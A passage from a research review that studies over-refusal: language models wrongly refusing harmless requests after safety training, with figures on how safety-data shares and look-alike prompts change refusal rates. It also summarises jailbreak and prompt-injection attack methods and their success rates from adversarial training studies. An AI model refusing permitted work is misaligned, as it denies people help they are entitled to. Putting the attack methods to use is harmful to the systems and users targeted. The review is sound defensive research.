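*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) went further and had an attacker and a defender learn from each other throughout training. The attacker first learned 20 ways to rewrite a request, because an untrained model often refused to write attacks. The two then took turns training. While the defender stayed fixed, reinforcement learning rewarded the attacker for prompts that drew harmful answers. Then the attacker stayed fixed while the defender was rewarded for safe responses. Half of the 30,000 starting requests were harmless, and the defender was penalized for refusing those.

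The researchers tested the defender with automated attacks that it hadn't trained on. They ran most of these against the finished defender, so the tests combine unseen kinds of attack with some adaptation to the defender. The table gives attack success rates on Qwen2.5-7B, in percent, with results for a successor, DACE.

| Attack | Before | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GCG, suffix search | 43.9 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
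| PAIR, repeated rewriting | 44.4 | 25.3 | 17.8 |
| TAP, a branching search over rewrites | 63.8 | 35.6 | 33.4 |
| AutoDAN, evolving prompts | 47.8 | 24.4 | 22.2 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0 | 54.7 | 42.8 |
| X-Teaming, multi-turn | 94.9 | 85.4 | 79.1 |

MAGIC reduced every attack success rate, but it halved only GCG's and hardly helped against X-Teaming. Protection therefore clearly carries over to new requests, but only partly to unseen kinds of attack and adaptive attackers. The choice of model also matters, since MAGIC protected a newer Qwen model well against X-Teaming in the ReSI experiments.

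Wen and colleagues also tested whether the attacker needs to keep learning. When they froze the attacker after its initial training, 12.7% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, compared with 19.8% for full MAGIC. But the frozen version answered 81.2% of harmless XSTest requests, compared with 94.5% for full MAGIC, and was much worse at following instructions. A changing attacker seems to have helped the defender tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The main comparison doesn't include the unseen attacks, so it can't show that regeneration improves transfer.

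*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) identifies a reason why training on known attacks might not protect against new ones. An attacker rewarded for success tends to settle on a few tricks, and a defender trained only against those may lose its resistance to older ones. After 300 training steps, MAGIC's attacker succeeded 14.3% of the time against four outside models, compared with 33.5% for an untrained attacker. The trained attacker was still producing new prompts, but they had become less effective.

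DACE sorts attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles, and gives the attacker extra reward for filling neglected cells. It also stores successful attacks and replays them to the defender. If a stored attack has succeeded $s$ times and failed $f$ times, its estimated threat is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

so an attack with one success and no failures scores 2/3, and three later failures bring it down to 1/3. Both counts shrink a little each round, which makes old results count for less. The program favours attacks with a high or uncertain estimate.

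Yu and colleagues' attacker succeeded 67.7% of the time against the same four outside models. Their defender did better than MAGIC's on every attack in the table and halved the success rates of GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN. On Llama 3.1 8B, it more than halved the success rates of all five single-turn attacks. It clearly failed against X-Teaming on Qwen2.5-7B, where the attack still succeeded against 79.1% of its targets. Every example in DACE's grid is a single message.

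*DARWIN* (2026) compares evolving and fixed attacks more directly, though it trains a guard, a separate model that screens prompts, rather than the assistant itself. The researchers left whole families of attack out of training. Early on, when the attacker had 50 strategies, attacks from those families succeeded 54% of the time. The rate fell to 26% as the pool grew to 200, while a guard trained on the fixed pool of 50 ended at 49%. But the evolving attacker also ended up with four times as many strategies, so part of the gain may come from variety rather than from evolving the attacks.

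A model can resist new attacks because it refuses too broadly. *CHASE* (2026) trains a defender against an attacker that developed its own rewrites without templates, and reports that the protection carried over to other attack methods. That would count as protection against unseen kinds of attack, but the defender also refused too many harmless requests involving fiction, games and role-play. Many jailbreaks use pretence, so a model that refuses all requests that involve pretence will resist many attacks it was not trained on.

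Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) ran the largest experiment of this type. In *GPT-Red*, they trained a prompt-injection attacker with about as much computing power as the company uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. Early versions trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the team trained the attacker against many defenders. In a smaller controlled experiment, defenders trained against an attacker that kept learning became more robust to held-out injections than those trained against a frozen one, even when the frozen attacker could query the defender and refine its attempts. This is the best evidence that regenerating attacks itself helps, at least for injections.

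OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6 and held some back for testing:

- For new variants, it trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested on the stronger half.
- For unfamiliar settings, it left out one dataset in each area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding.
- For attacks from another source, it used injections that people had written for a 2025 competition.

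GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the held-back attacks in every group and 89% in the best one. It resisted all of the human-written injections, though these were written to target older models. When GPT-Red made new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the competition's scenarios, and could test and revise them, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded.

That is a strong result on the adaptive test, but GPT-Red had also supplied the attacks used to train GPT-5.6, and Wallace and colleagues note that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't cover. The 4% is also an average over attempts, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 4% chance each time would succeed at least once in 20 tries with probability $1 - 0.96^{20} \approx 56\%$, though real attempts aren't independent and some scenarios may be impossible to break.

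## How large the safety share should be

Developers also have to decide how much safety data to mix with everything else. The shares that researchers use or recommend range from about 1% of the training set to all of it. Much of this spread comes from differences between their experiments. Some teams were trying to make a model safer, while others were trying to keep it safe during later training. They also changed the share in different ways, by adding safety data, adding general data, or swapping one for the other.

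### Installing or strengthening safety

Meta published an early experiment with Llama 2 in 2023. It kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and fine-tuned six versions of the pretrained model, adding anything from none to all of a set of about 100,000 safety examples. Meta labels these versions 0% to 100%, but the labels give the fraction of the safety set that each version used. Even the "100%" version had a safety share of only about 10%:

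$$\frac{100{,}000}{900{,}000 + 100{,}000} = 10\%$$

As Meta added safety data, the average score from its safety reward model rose, while the average helpfulness score stayed about level. But on 210 harmless prompts that looked adversarial, wrongful refusals rose from 15% to 27%. That is about 25 more refusals, too many to be explained by chance. On ordinary helpfulness prompts the rate never exceeded about 0.05%, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed the problem. No version went above a 10% share of safety data, so the experiment doesn't show where adding more would stop helping.

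In 2024, Aakanksha and colleagues tested safety shares of 0%, 15% and 100%. They trained Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model, in six languages with both SFT and DPO. The 0% set had 60,000 general examples, the 15% set had 30,000 general and 5,457 safety examples, and the 100% set had only the 5,457 safety examples. Going from 0% to 15% thus halved the general data as well as adding safety data.

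With the 15% set, harmful responses fell by 56.6% after SFT and by 54.7% after SFT followed by DPO. The models also improved on ordinary open-ended questions, where GPT-4 preferred their answers to the original model's 67.4% and 71% of the time. The researchers describe 15% as realistic for a production model. They treat 100% as an upper bound for safety and expected it to damage general performance. They tried nothing on either side of 15%, so that share is workable but may not be the best.

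The choice of safety examples could matter even when their share stayed the same. The team distinguished prompts that are harmful everywhere from "local" ones, whose harm depends on a particular culture or history. At a 15% share, the DPO model gave harmful responses to 12.9% of the universally harmful prompts when its safety data covered both kinds of harm, and to 8.0% when the data covered only local harms. The measured rates also depended heavily on the judge. GPT-4 rated 11.2% of the SFT model's responses as harmful, while native speakers rated 25.6% as harmful in a sample of 100 prompts per language.

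Menezes and colleagues found that wrongful refusals on Manacá nearly doubled, to 17 of 34 harmless requests, when general data fell from about 49% to 10.6% of the mixture. Two later changes reduced them, and an intermediate version helps separate the effects. Raising the general data from 200 to 1,700 examples, with nothing else changed, cut wrongful refusals from 17 to 8. Raising the helpful answers from 145 to 280 then cut them to 4, but with only 34 requests this second drop could easily be chance.

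For the scan, the team kept 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers fixed and varied the general data from 10% to 60% of the mixture in ten-point steps. They ran SFT once on each mixture, starting from the same model each time, and tested each resulting model on 16 harmful and 34 harmless requests. The table shows five of the six mixtures, with example counts calculated from these percentages.

| General data | General examples | Refusals as share of mixture | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
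|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 202 | 76% | 16 of 16 | 11 of 34 |
| 30% | 780 | 59% | 16 of 16 | 5 of 34 |
| 40% | 1,213 | 51% | 15 of 16 | 3 of 34 |
| 50% | 1,819 | 42% | 14 of 16 | 2 of 34 |
| 60% | 2,729 | 34% | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

The drop from 11 wrongful refusals to 2 is probably real, since an exact test gives a difference that large about a 1% chance of arising by luck. So 10% general data was too little for this model. The differences between 30% and 60% are another matter. Menezes and colleagues recommend 40% and describe the range from 40% to 50% as the best compromise, although they warn that the samples are small. They rank the mixtures by the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests refused, $a$, and the share of harmless requests answered, $b$:

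$$H = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

This gives 92.1 for 30% general data, 92.5 for 40% and 90.7 for 50%. The 60% mixture scores 90.9 by the same formula, slightly above the 50% mixture, even though the team regards 60% as past the optimum.

Over-refusal rose again at 60%, and the team is reluctant to dismiss this as noise because it appeared among both ordinary and sensitive harmless requests. But the whole rise from 50% to 60% was two requests, one in each group. The team's chosen model is a useful check on how much results vary. It had 48.3% general data and the same number of refusals and helpful answers, so its mixture was almost identical to the 50% one in the scan. Yet it wrongly refused 4 harmless requests instead of 2, a difference as large as the one between the 50% and 60% mixtures.

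Reliably distinguishing wrongful refusal rates of 5.9% and 11.8% would require about 360 harmless prompts for each model, if the two sets of results are treated as independent. The safety figures are even less precise, because a model that refuses all 16 harmful requests could still fail to refuse nearly one in five in a larger test.

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, concluded instead that developers should leave general data out of safety training altogether. They worked with Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 at 7 and 72 billion. All four had already been through safety training, so the aim was to make them more resistant to jailbreaks.

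The Egida dataset contains 2,949 harmful requests, most of which also appear in 20 jailbreak styles. For each model, the researchers selected prompts that had drawn an unsafe response. They built DPO pairs with that response as the dispreferred answer and a safe response from an unrelated model as the preferred one, which produced between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs per model. They then tried mixtures with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% general preference data, which they call "safe data".

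On topics and jailbreak styles absent from the training data, every mixture that included general data left the model more vulnerable to attack than training on safety pairs alone. This is unsurprising when the total number of pairs is fixed, because each general pair replaces a safety pair. But general data still didn't help when mixtures were compared by the number of safety pairs they contained. One possible reason is that general preference data mostly reward helpful, compliant answers, which may counteract the pairs that reward refusal.

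They report only attack success for these mixtures, but the main reason to include general data is to prevent other kinds of damage. Their tests of models trained on safety pairs alone suggest such damage can be serious. After training on nearly 4,000 pairs, the 70-billion-parameter Llama refused more than 20% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. The other three models stayed fairly stable.

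In a further experiment with 50,000 training examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama refused up to 35% of the prompts in the main OR-Bench set and 70% in its hard subset. The large Qwen model remained stable even with 100,000 examples. The team counted refusals by matching keywords, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the change is too large to dismiss. Some general data might well have given the Llama models a better balance, though with a somewhat higher attack success rate.

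### Preserving safety during later training

A developer who fine-tunes a safety-trained model on a new task would ideally mix in some of its original safety data, but companies rarely publish that data. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) therefore have the model generate a substitute. They prompt it to recall requests it might have refused, covering 38 kinds of harm, and filter out duplicates and irrelevant results. The model then answers each request, and a second model, WildGuard, flags the unsafe answers. These become the "difficult" cases, and the original model replaces the unsafe answers with refusals.

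The researchers varied the share of this safety data from 0% to 30% while fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B with SFT. They kept the total number of examples fixed. For the math tasks, GSM8K and MATH, the total was 7,168, so a 10% share meant about 717 safety examples and a 30% share about 2,150.

One recommendation is a safety share of 10%. At that share, OLMo's rate of harmful responses on WildJailbreak fell from 2.94% to 1.67% after training on GSM8K, and from 3.02% to 1.38% after training on MATH. In most cases, though, the rate rose again as the share approached 30%. Llama 3's rate on the same test rose from 0.86% to 8.07% with GSM8K and from 0.62% to 4.54% with MATH.

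This rise looks much less alarming next to the other results for Llama 3. Before any fine-tuning, the model gave harmful responses to 10.50% of the WildJailbreak prompts. Training on GSM8K without safety data raised this to 22.88%. So although going above a 10% safety share lost much of the added protection, even the 30% mixture left the model slightly safer than it was before fine-tuning, and far safer than training without safety data did.

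The rise on GSM8K is probably too large to be noise. Fang and colleagues ran each experiment three times. With a 10% share, Llama 3's average harm score across four tests had a standard deviation of only 0.19 points, although runs at 30% may vary more. The more serious limitation is that they didn't measure over-refusal, so they couldn't tell whether the model had started refusing harmless requests at 10%.

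In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of safety data and measured attack success on three benchmarks and over-refusal on XSTest. They fine-tuned Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral on GSM8K with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The safety examples came from Aegis or BeaverTails.

A small amount of Aegis data reduced attack success sharply, but adding more sometimes raised it again. Larger shares of BeaverTails generally made the models less safe, though choosing the examples with the team's selection method limited this damage. Mixtures that reduced attack success also tended to increase over-refusal, so the share with the lowest attack success rate wasn't necessarily the best.

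The difference between the datasets was already clear at one safety example per 100 task examples, or about 72 safety examples in all. Attacks on Llama 3 succeeded 30.96% of the time after it was trained on GSM8K without safety data. Adding randomly chosen Aegis examples lowered this to 5.37%, while adding the same number from BeaverTails raised it to 67.68%. For Qwen 2.5, the rates were 15.63% without safety data, 13.46% with Aegis and 28.45% with BeaverTails. Mistral was so vulnerable without safety data, at 90.27%, that BeaverTails made no difference, but Aegis cut its rate to 27.85%.

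### Why more safety data might increase harm

It is easy to see how too many refusals could make a model overcautious. It is much less obvious why they should make it more willing to help with harmful requests. Fang and colleagues suggest that a large amount of added data causes "distributional drift", with noise gradually blurring the boundary between safe and unsafe requests. They don't test this, and their own theory gives no reason to expect it. If $r$ is the safety share, their bound on the loss of safety has the form

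$$G = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\right) + \text{mismatch}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

The mismatch terms measure how much the generated data differ from the original safety data, and they don't depend on $r$. The first term shrinks as the share grows, because $1/\lambda$ falls from 9 at a 10% share to about 2.3 at 30%. A bound limits only how bad the outcome can be, so a rise in harm doesn't contradict it. But under the theory, more safety data should, if anything, help.

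The noise explanation also holds only if the larger samples are worse than the smaller ones. But both come from the same generated pool, and drawing more examples at random doesn't change their average quality. The task data isn't an obvious cause either. Training on the mathematics problems is what weakened the model's safety, and because the total is fixed, the 30% mixture has fewer of those problems than the 10% mixture.

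Another possibility is that the difficult cases ran out. Fang and colleagues draw half of the safety sample from these cases if there are enough. They generated 19,456 requests before filtering, and unsafe answers typically account for less than 10% of the data. One filter alone removes about a tenth of the requests, which leaves fewer than 1,750 difficult cases and perhaps far fewer. A 10% safety share needs about 358 of them, and a 30% share about 1,075. If Llama 3 had only 600, for instance, they would make up half of the safety data at a 10% share but 28% at a 30% share.

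This could matter because the difficult cases provided most of the protection for Llama 3. Its harm score, averaged over five tasks, was 6.28% with no safety data, 4.99% with a 10% share that excluded the difficult cases, and 0.58% with a 10% share that included them. The difficult cases made little difference for OLMo, which scored 0.55% without them and 0.50% with them. Both of the large increases that Fang and colleagues cite are for Llama 3.

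Still, a shortage of difficult cases can't be the whole explanation, because their number wouldn't fall as the safety share rose. The additional easy examples would also have to do some harm, which they might if some are helpful answers to suspicious-looking requests that WildGuard accepted as safe. The obvious test would be to repeat the 30% run with enough difficult cases to make up half of the safety data.

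Zhang and colleagues explain the increase with Aegis differently. They suspect that the selected examples cover too few kinds of harm, so the model overfits to those and fails on the rest. This explanation is plausible for examples chosen by their scoring method, which ranks each one separately and doesn't require variety. It is less convincing for random samples, because drawing more examples from the same dataset should widen the coverage. A breakdown of the failures by type of harm would help settle the question, but they don't report one.

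Chance may explain the increase with Aegis. Fang and colleagues also tested Aegis, at a 10% share, on Llama 3 and GSM8K. Their three runs had an average harm score of 6.90% and a standard deviation of 4.64 points. Zhang and colleagues used different training settings and tests, so that standard deviation doesn't apply exactly to their results. But with that much variation, two runs with the same share could easily differ by five points or more, and Zhang and colleagues don't report repeating their runs.

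Their explanation for BeaverTails, that the dataset contains poor examples, has much better support. Fang and colleagues independently found the same problem. They removed every BeaverTails response labelled unsafe, and a 10% share of the rest still raised Llama 3's average harm score from 6.28% to 31.60%, OLMo's from 0.95% to 14.01% and Qwen's from 16.41% to 42.21%. A response labelled "safe" isn't always a refusal, and training on one that isn't may teach the model to go along with harmful-sounding requests. One of the examples that Zhang and colleagues' method ranked lowest is a question about slipping an insect into someone's food. The supposedly safe response doesn't refuse, but Llama 3's own answer does. Adding more examples like this would make the model worse.

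### Why the recommended shares disagree

The table shows how little the experiments have in common. "General" data here includes data for a new task.

| Experiment | Aim | Method | Held fixed | Safety shares tried | Over-refusal measured for each share | Favoured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Install | Fine-tuning | General data | 0–10% | Yes | None named |
| Aakanksha and colleagues | Install | SFT and DPO | Neither total nor general data | 0%, 15%, 100% | No | 15%, as realistic |
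| Menezes and colleagues | Install | SFT | Safety data | 40–90%, counting helpful answers | Yes | 60% |
| Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues | Strengthen | DPO | Total, or number of safety pairs | 0–100% | No | 100% |
| Fang and colleagues | Preserve | SFT | Total | 0–30% | No | 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Preserve | SFT with LoRA | Training settings | Several small shares | Yes | Depends on the dataset |

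The safety share in the SFT studies ranges from 10% to 60%, mostly because the studies had different tasks. Llama 3 already handled about nine in ten WildJailbreak prompts safely when Fang and colleagues began, so the safety data only had to maintain and improve on existing behaviour. Manacá started with almost no such behaviour. The 60% also covers only Manacá's short final stage of training, so it is not a guide to the safety share of a developer's entire fine-tuning set.

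The meaning of a share also depends on what a team holds fixed. When Fang and colleagues went from 10% to 30%, they added about 1,430 safety examples and removed the same number of task examples. Menezes and colleagues could raise refusals from 34% to 51% of their mixture without adding any, by using less general data. Their scan therefore shows how much general data to combine with a given set of refusals, while Meta's experiment shows how much safety data to combine with a given set of helpful answers. Neither experiment shows what would happen if a developer with a fixed training budget had to trade one kind of data for the other.

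Data quality can matter more than the size of the safety share. On GSM8K, replacing 72 random Aegis examples with 72 from BeaverTails changed Llama 3's attack success rate by 62 points, compared with a 7-point difference between the 10% and 30% shares in Fang and colleagues' experiment. The two figures come from different tests and training settings, but the gap is large enough to suggest that developers should check the target responses before adjusting the share. It is best to leave out a dataset entirely if every addition from it makes the model less safe.

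Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' preference for pure safety data may be partly due to their training method. They used DPO, whose reference model limits how far the model drifts from its earlier behaviour. The SFT loss has no such limit, so general data have to prevent the drift instead. This could be why training on safety pairs alone didn't make three of their four models refuse many more harmless requests. But the researchers also started from capable, well-trained models and used a very low learning rate, either of which might have had the same effect. Aakanksha and colleagues trained with both methods on the same mixtures but didn't measure over-refusal, so they couldn't show whether DPO needs less general data to prevent it.

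The most important omission in these studies is over-refusal, because researchers who don't measure it tend to favour whichever share produces the fewest harmful responses. Where researchers did measure it, over-refusal usually rose as safety improved. It increased with the safety share in Llama 2 and across most of the Manacá scan, and it generally increased as attack success fell in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The recommendations to use 100% and 10% safety data both come from experiments that couldn't detect over-refusal. A developer could reasonably start near 10% when preserving safety, but would also need to test the model on harmless requests before settling on that share.

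## How many harmless look-alikes the mixture needs

General data often fails to prevent over-refusal because most of it looks nothing like the prompts that models wrongly refuse. If every training prompt that uses role-play or mentions an exploit gets a refusal, a model may learn to refuse all such prompts. Thousands of recipes and grammar questions won't correct this because they contain neither feature.

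Harmless look-alikes do contradict it. Here is an invented pair:

- To refuse: "You are a pirate captain. Tell your crew how to get into my neighbour's email account."
- To answer: "You are a pirate captain. Tell your crew how to choose a strong password for an email account."

Both prompts have the pirate and the email account, so the model has to use the purpose of the request to tell them apart.

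A simplified calculation shows how the numbers matter. Suppose the data contain $n$ harmful prompts and $m$ look-alikes with the same frame, and a model notices only the frame, so it refuses them all with the same probability $p$. If each response is a single choice between refusing and answering, the loss is

$$L(p) = -n\log p - m\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = n/(n+m)$. With no look-alikes, the model can reach zero loss by refusing everything in the frame. With equal numbers, the best it can do is refuse half the time, at a loss of about 0.69 per example, and it can only improve by paying attention to intent. Even one look-alike for every eight harmful prompts leaves a loss of 0.35. General prompts outside the frame don't enter the formula at all.

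### What models learn to refuse

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested whether models pick up rules like this. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training request and keep everything else. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video also contains the harmless acts of asking for help and making a video. An uncensored Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests before safety training and 100% after SFT on refusals alone. When benign examples had 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71.4%. It refused 45.4% of looser paraphrases that dropped several details, so refusals were more common for requests closer to the training prompts.

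The researchers then replaced their benign data, about 22,000 Alpaca examples, with 248 cleaned-up requests and helpful answers. Wrongful refusals fell from 57.2% to 21.1% on Koala, a set of everyday chatbot prompts, and from 99.1% to 5.4% on SQL tasks. But the attack success rate on SorryBench, a set of unsafe requests, rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the look-alikes. The model trained with Alpaca refused 95.8% of grade-school maths problems, a far higher rate than other teams have reported for mixtures of refusals and Alpaca. The paper also describes its method as bringing refusals below the original model's level, but the original model refused only 5% of the Koala prompts.

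The wording of refusals may add to the problem. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) argues that when many target responses open with the same stock refusal, the model associates that refusal with surface features of the harmful prompts.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* has the clearest test of whether general data can replace look-alikes. Its models answer questions about an image in text and locate things in the image by returning a point or a box. The mixture for Qwen3-VL-8B had 120 refusals, 1,400 look-alikes and 1,548 ordinary examples of locating objects.

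Some of the harmful requests, such as picking which of two people is a researcher, can only be answered with a stereotype. To make a harmless look-alike, the team added a sentence stating what each person does. The original model wrote the answers, and the team kept the ones that were correct and weren't refusals.

The researchers then retrained the model from the start with parts of the mixture missing. All figures are percentages. MOSSBench is an outside test of harmless requests about images, which the model answers in text.

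| Training data | Harmful location requests refused | Harmless location requests refused, direct harm | Harmless location requests refused, social bias | Harmless text requests refused, MOSSBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 9.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 15.3 |
| Full mixture | 96.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 24.7 |
| No look-alikes | 99.8 | 68.0 | 100.0 | 91.3 |
| No general data | 96.1 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 26.3 |
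| No social-bias data | 93.5 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 26.3 |
| No text safety data | 94.2 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 55.0 |

Without look-alikes, the model refused every harmless request in the social-bias test, even though it had trained on 1,548 ordinary location tasks. Removing the ordinary tasks but keeping the look-alikes made almost no difference. The share of refusals in the training mixture can't explain these results, because it was 7.2% without look-alikes and 7.9% without ordinary tasks.

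The benefit of look-alikes carried over to new subjects better than to new forms of answer. The model trained without social-bias data still refused 73.4% of the harmful location requests involving social bias, and only 3.3% of the harmless ones. But when the researchers removed the text examples and kept 400 location look-alikes, refusals on MOSSBench more than doubled. The helpful answers in that mixture were all coordinates, and only the refusals were written in ordinary sentences, so the model could have learned to refuse whenever a request called for sentences.

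### Jailbreak-style look-alikes, one for one

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* measures what look-alikes do for prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. The researchers worked with two Llama 3 models that already had safety training. They took 5,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts and sampled 64 responses to each from the model they were about to train. A prompt's hardness is the share of those responses that at least two of three judge models call harmful:

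$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{harmful responses}}{64}$$

For the 8-billion-parameter model, 2,607 prompts never produced a harmful response, so there was nothing to correct. Another 5 always did, so there was no safe response to use as a target. The target for each of the remaining 2,388 prompts was one of the model's own safe responses.

The researchers trained one version on the hardest 1,194 prompts and another on a random 1,194. The model had little to learn from the easier half, since 76% of those prompts had succeeded in at most 3 of 64 tries. In two further runs, the researchers alternated the same harmful prompts with an equal number of harmless WildJailbreak prompts written in a jailbreak style, for which the model had also written the helpful answers. The table shows the results for the larger model, in percent.

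| Training data | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused, WildJailbreak | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused, WildGuardMix | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 11.5 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 4.5 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 80.4 | 32.0 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 74.3 | 35.7 |
| Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1 | 49.0 | 51.2 | 14.3 |
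| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9 | 30.0 | 39.8 | 16.7 |

Training on harmful prompts alone taught the model to refuse most prompts that looked like a jailbreak, including 74–84% of the harmless ones. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data cut that rate to 30–51%, but attack success rose by 3.0 points with the hardest prompts and 4.8 with random ones. The 3-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern but stayed more cautious, refusing 52–72% of harmless jailbreak-style prompts even after training with look-alikes.

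Compared with the random half, choosing the hardest prompts lowered attack success by 2.8 points but raised refusals of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts by 19 points. If harmful and harmless prompts of this kind were equally common, a harmful answer would have to be about seven times as bad as a wrongful refusal to justify the harder set.

On another set of attacks, from WildGuardMix, the look-alikes cancelled nearly all of the added protection. The original 8-billion-parameter model failed on 3.2% of these attacks, the version trained on hard prompts and look-alikes on 2.9%, and the version trained on random prompts and look-alikes on 4.4%. These figures contradict the paper's text, which says that attack success stays well below the original model's on all three of its safety tests.

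The researchers argue that plain harmless prompts would have worked less well, because over-refusal mostly affects prompts that look like attacks. This is plausible, but they never mixed plain prompts with the harmful ones to check. They also tried only one ratio.

### Which kind of look-alike works

Look-alikes work more like general data when they resemble their harmful counterparts less. Xue and colleagues varied how closely their look-alikes resembled the harmful prompts. The model refused 21.1% of the Koala prompts with the closest versions, 54.6% after GPT-4o removed one detail from each look-alike, and 60.3% with several details removed. Attack success on SorryBench fell from 8.0% with the closest versions to 3.5% with one detail removed and 4.2% with several removed.

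In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) build harmless look-alikes from individual words in harmful prompts. They hide each word in turn and measure how much the probability of refusal changes. GPT-4o then writes a harmless request using the most influential words. Adding these requests to the SFT data for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model cut wrongful refusals from 48.7% to 28.0%, averaged over three tests. Using random words instead cut them to 35.3%, but WildJailbreak attacks then succeeded 37.2% of the time, compared with 24.0% for the influential words.

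Different look-alikes can also fix different errors. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. After training on one set of about 40,000 refusals and no benign data, the model's refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts rose from 2% to 74%, although those prompts look little like propaganda.

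The team then tried several kinds of benign data, training the model to stay close to its original behaviour on all of them:

- General prompts helped more when the answers came from the model itself. Replacing another model's answers with its own reduced XSTest refusals from 15.2% to 5.2%.
- Boundary prompts share a subject with a harmful request but ask for facts, such as what role a border agency played in a policy instead of an argument that it acted maliciously. Adding about 5,000 cut refusals of similar harmless prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of their harmful counterparts fell from 91.9% to 87.7%.
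- Dangerous-sounding prompts include figures of speech and violent verbs applied to objects. They reduced XSTest refusals too, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether they made harmful answers more or less common.

Boundary prompts had a very local effect. In a longer training run, they cut refusals near the political boundary from 53.0% to 4.6% but left XSTest refusals unchanged at 13.2%. In a DeepSeek model, they cut refusals near the boundary from 82.0% to 28.7%, while XSTest refusals rose slightly. A developer who measured only XSTest would have missed the reduction near the boundary.

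There is less evidence about multi-turn conversations. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) trains a detector on 98,626 conversations, 51% of them safe. Some of the safe ones are long or grow steadily more complex, as escalation attacks do. *TRACE* (2026) combines 4,000 adversarial conversations with 2,400 on ordinary topics and a further set on sensitive but harmless topics. Both use look-alikes for the same reason the Virginia Tech team used harmless twins, but neither reports how results change with the number of look-alikes.

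### Counting them by form

The ratios that teams have used differ by a factor of nearly a hundred.

| Mixture | Harmful prompts | Look-alikes | Look-alikes per harmful prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Visual Grounding Safety | 120 | 1,400 | 11.7 |
| Self-Mined Hardness | 1,194 | 1,194 | 1.0 |
| Less is Safer | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1.0 |
| Manacá | 1,539 | 280 | 0.18 |
| Safety for Whom?, boundary prompts | 40,293 | 5,000 | 0.12 |

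Only *Less is Safer* varied the number of look-alikes over a wide range with everything else fixed. With 1,200 safety examples, wrongful refusals stopped falling once the mixture also had 1,200 look-alikes. A one-to-one ratio is therefore a reasonable starting point, though the boundary prompts worked at a much lower ratio.

How the look-alikes are spread matters more than their total number. In the calculation above, $n$ and $m$ count prompts that share a frame, so the model still refuses every prompt in a frame with no look-alikes, however many look-alikes other frames have. A developer with 1,000 role-play refusals and 1,000 harmless chemistry questions has no look-alikes for role-play. The developer would do better to list the frames, sensitive terms and answer formats that appear among the refusals, and check that each also appears with a helpful answer.

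### Whether attackers can borrow a trusted form

If a model learns that role-play often comes with a harmless request, attackers may succeed more often by using role-play. Attack success rose in most of these experiments. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), adding 100 benign examples substantially reduced over-refusal, which had been as high as 54.7%, but raised attack success from 1.3–2.0% to 4.0–7.3%.

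Models carry habits from look-alikes into their responses to attacks. In the Less is Safer data, 65.2% of the answers to look-alikes end with a hope that the answer helps. Li and colleagues found that the model trained on this data ended 20.0% of its safe answers to jailbreaks the same way, while a model trained only on the safety examples never did. In the cases they published, the first model helped with the legitimate part of the request and declined the rest. Those answers were safe, but partial help leaves more room for mistakes than a flat refusal.

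A rise in attack success, however, may only mean that the model has become less likely to refuse any request, not that it has learned to treat a particular form as safe. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested three ways of reducing wrongful refusals without retraining, and all three also made models comply with more unsafe prompts.

The WildJailbreak results test the objection more directly, because the dataset disguises its harmful and harmless prompts with the same tactics. If the look-alikes had taught the 8-billion-parameter model to comply with prompts disguised this way, attack success should have returned to the original 11.5% or gone higher. It reached only 5.1% with the hardest prompts and 7.9% with random ones. In the original WildJailbreak experiments, adding harmless examples made human-written jailbreaks less successful.

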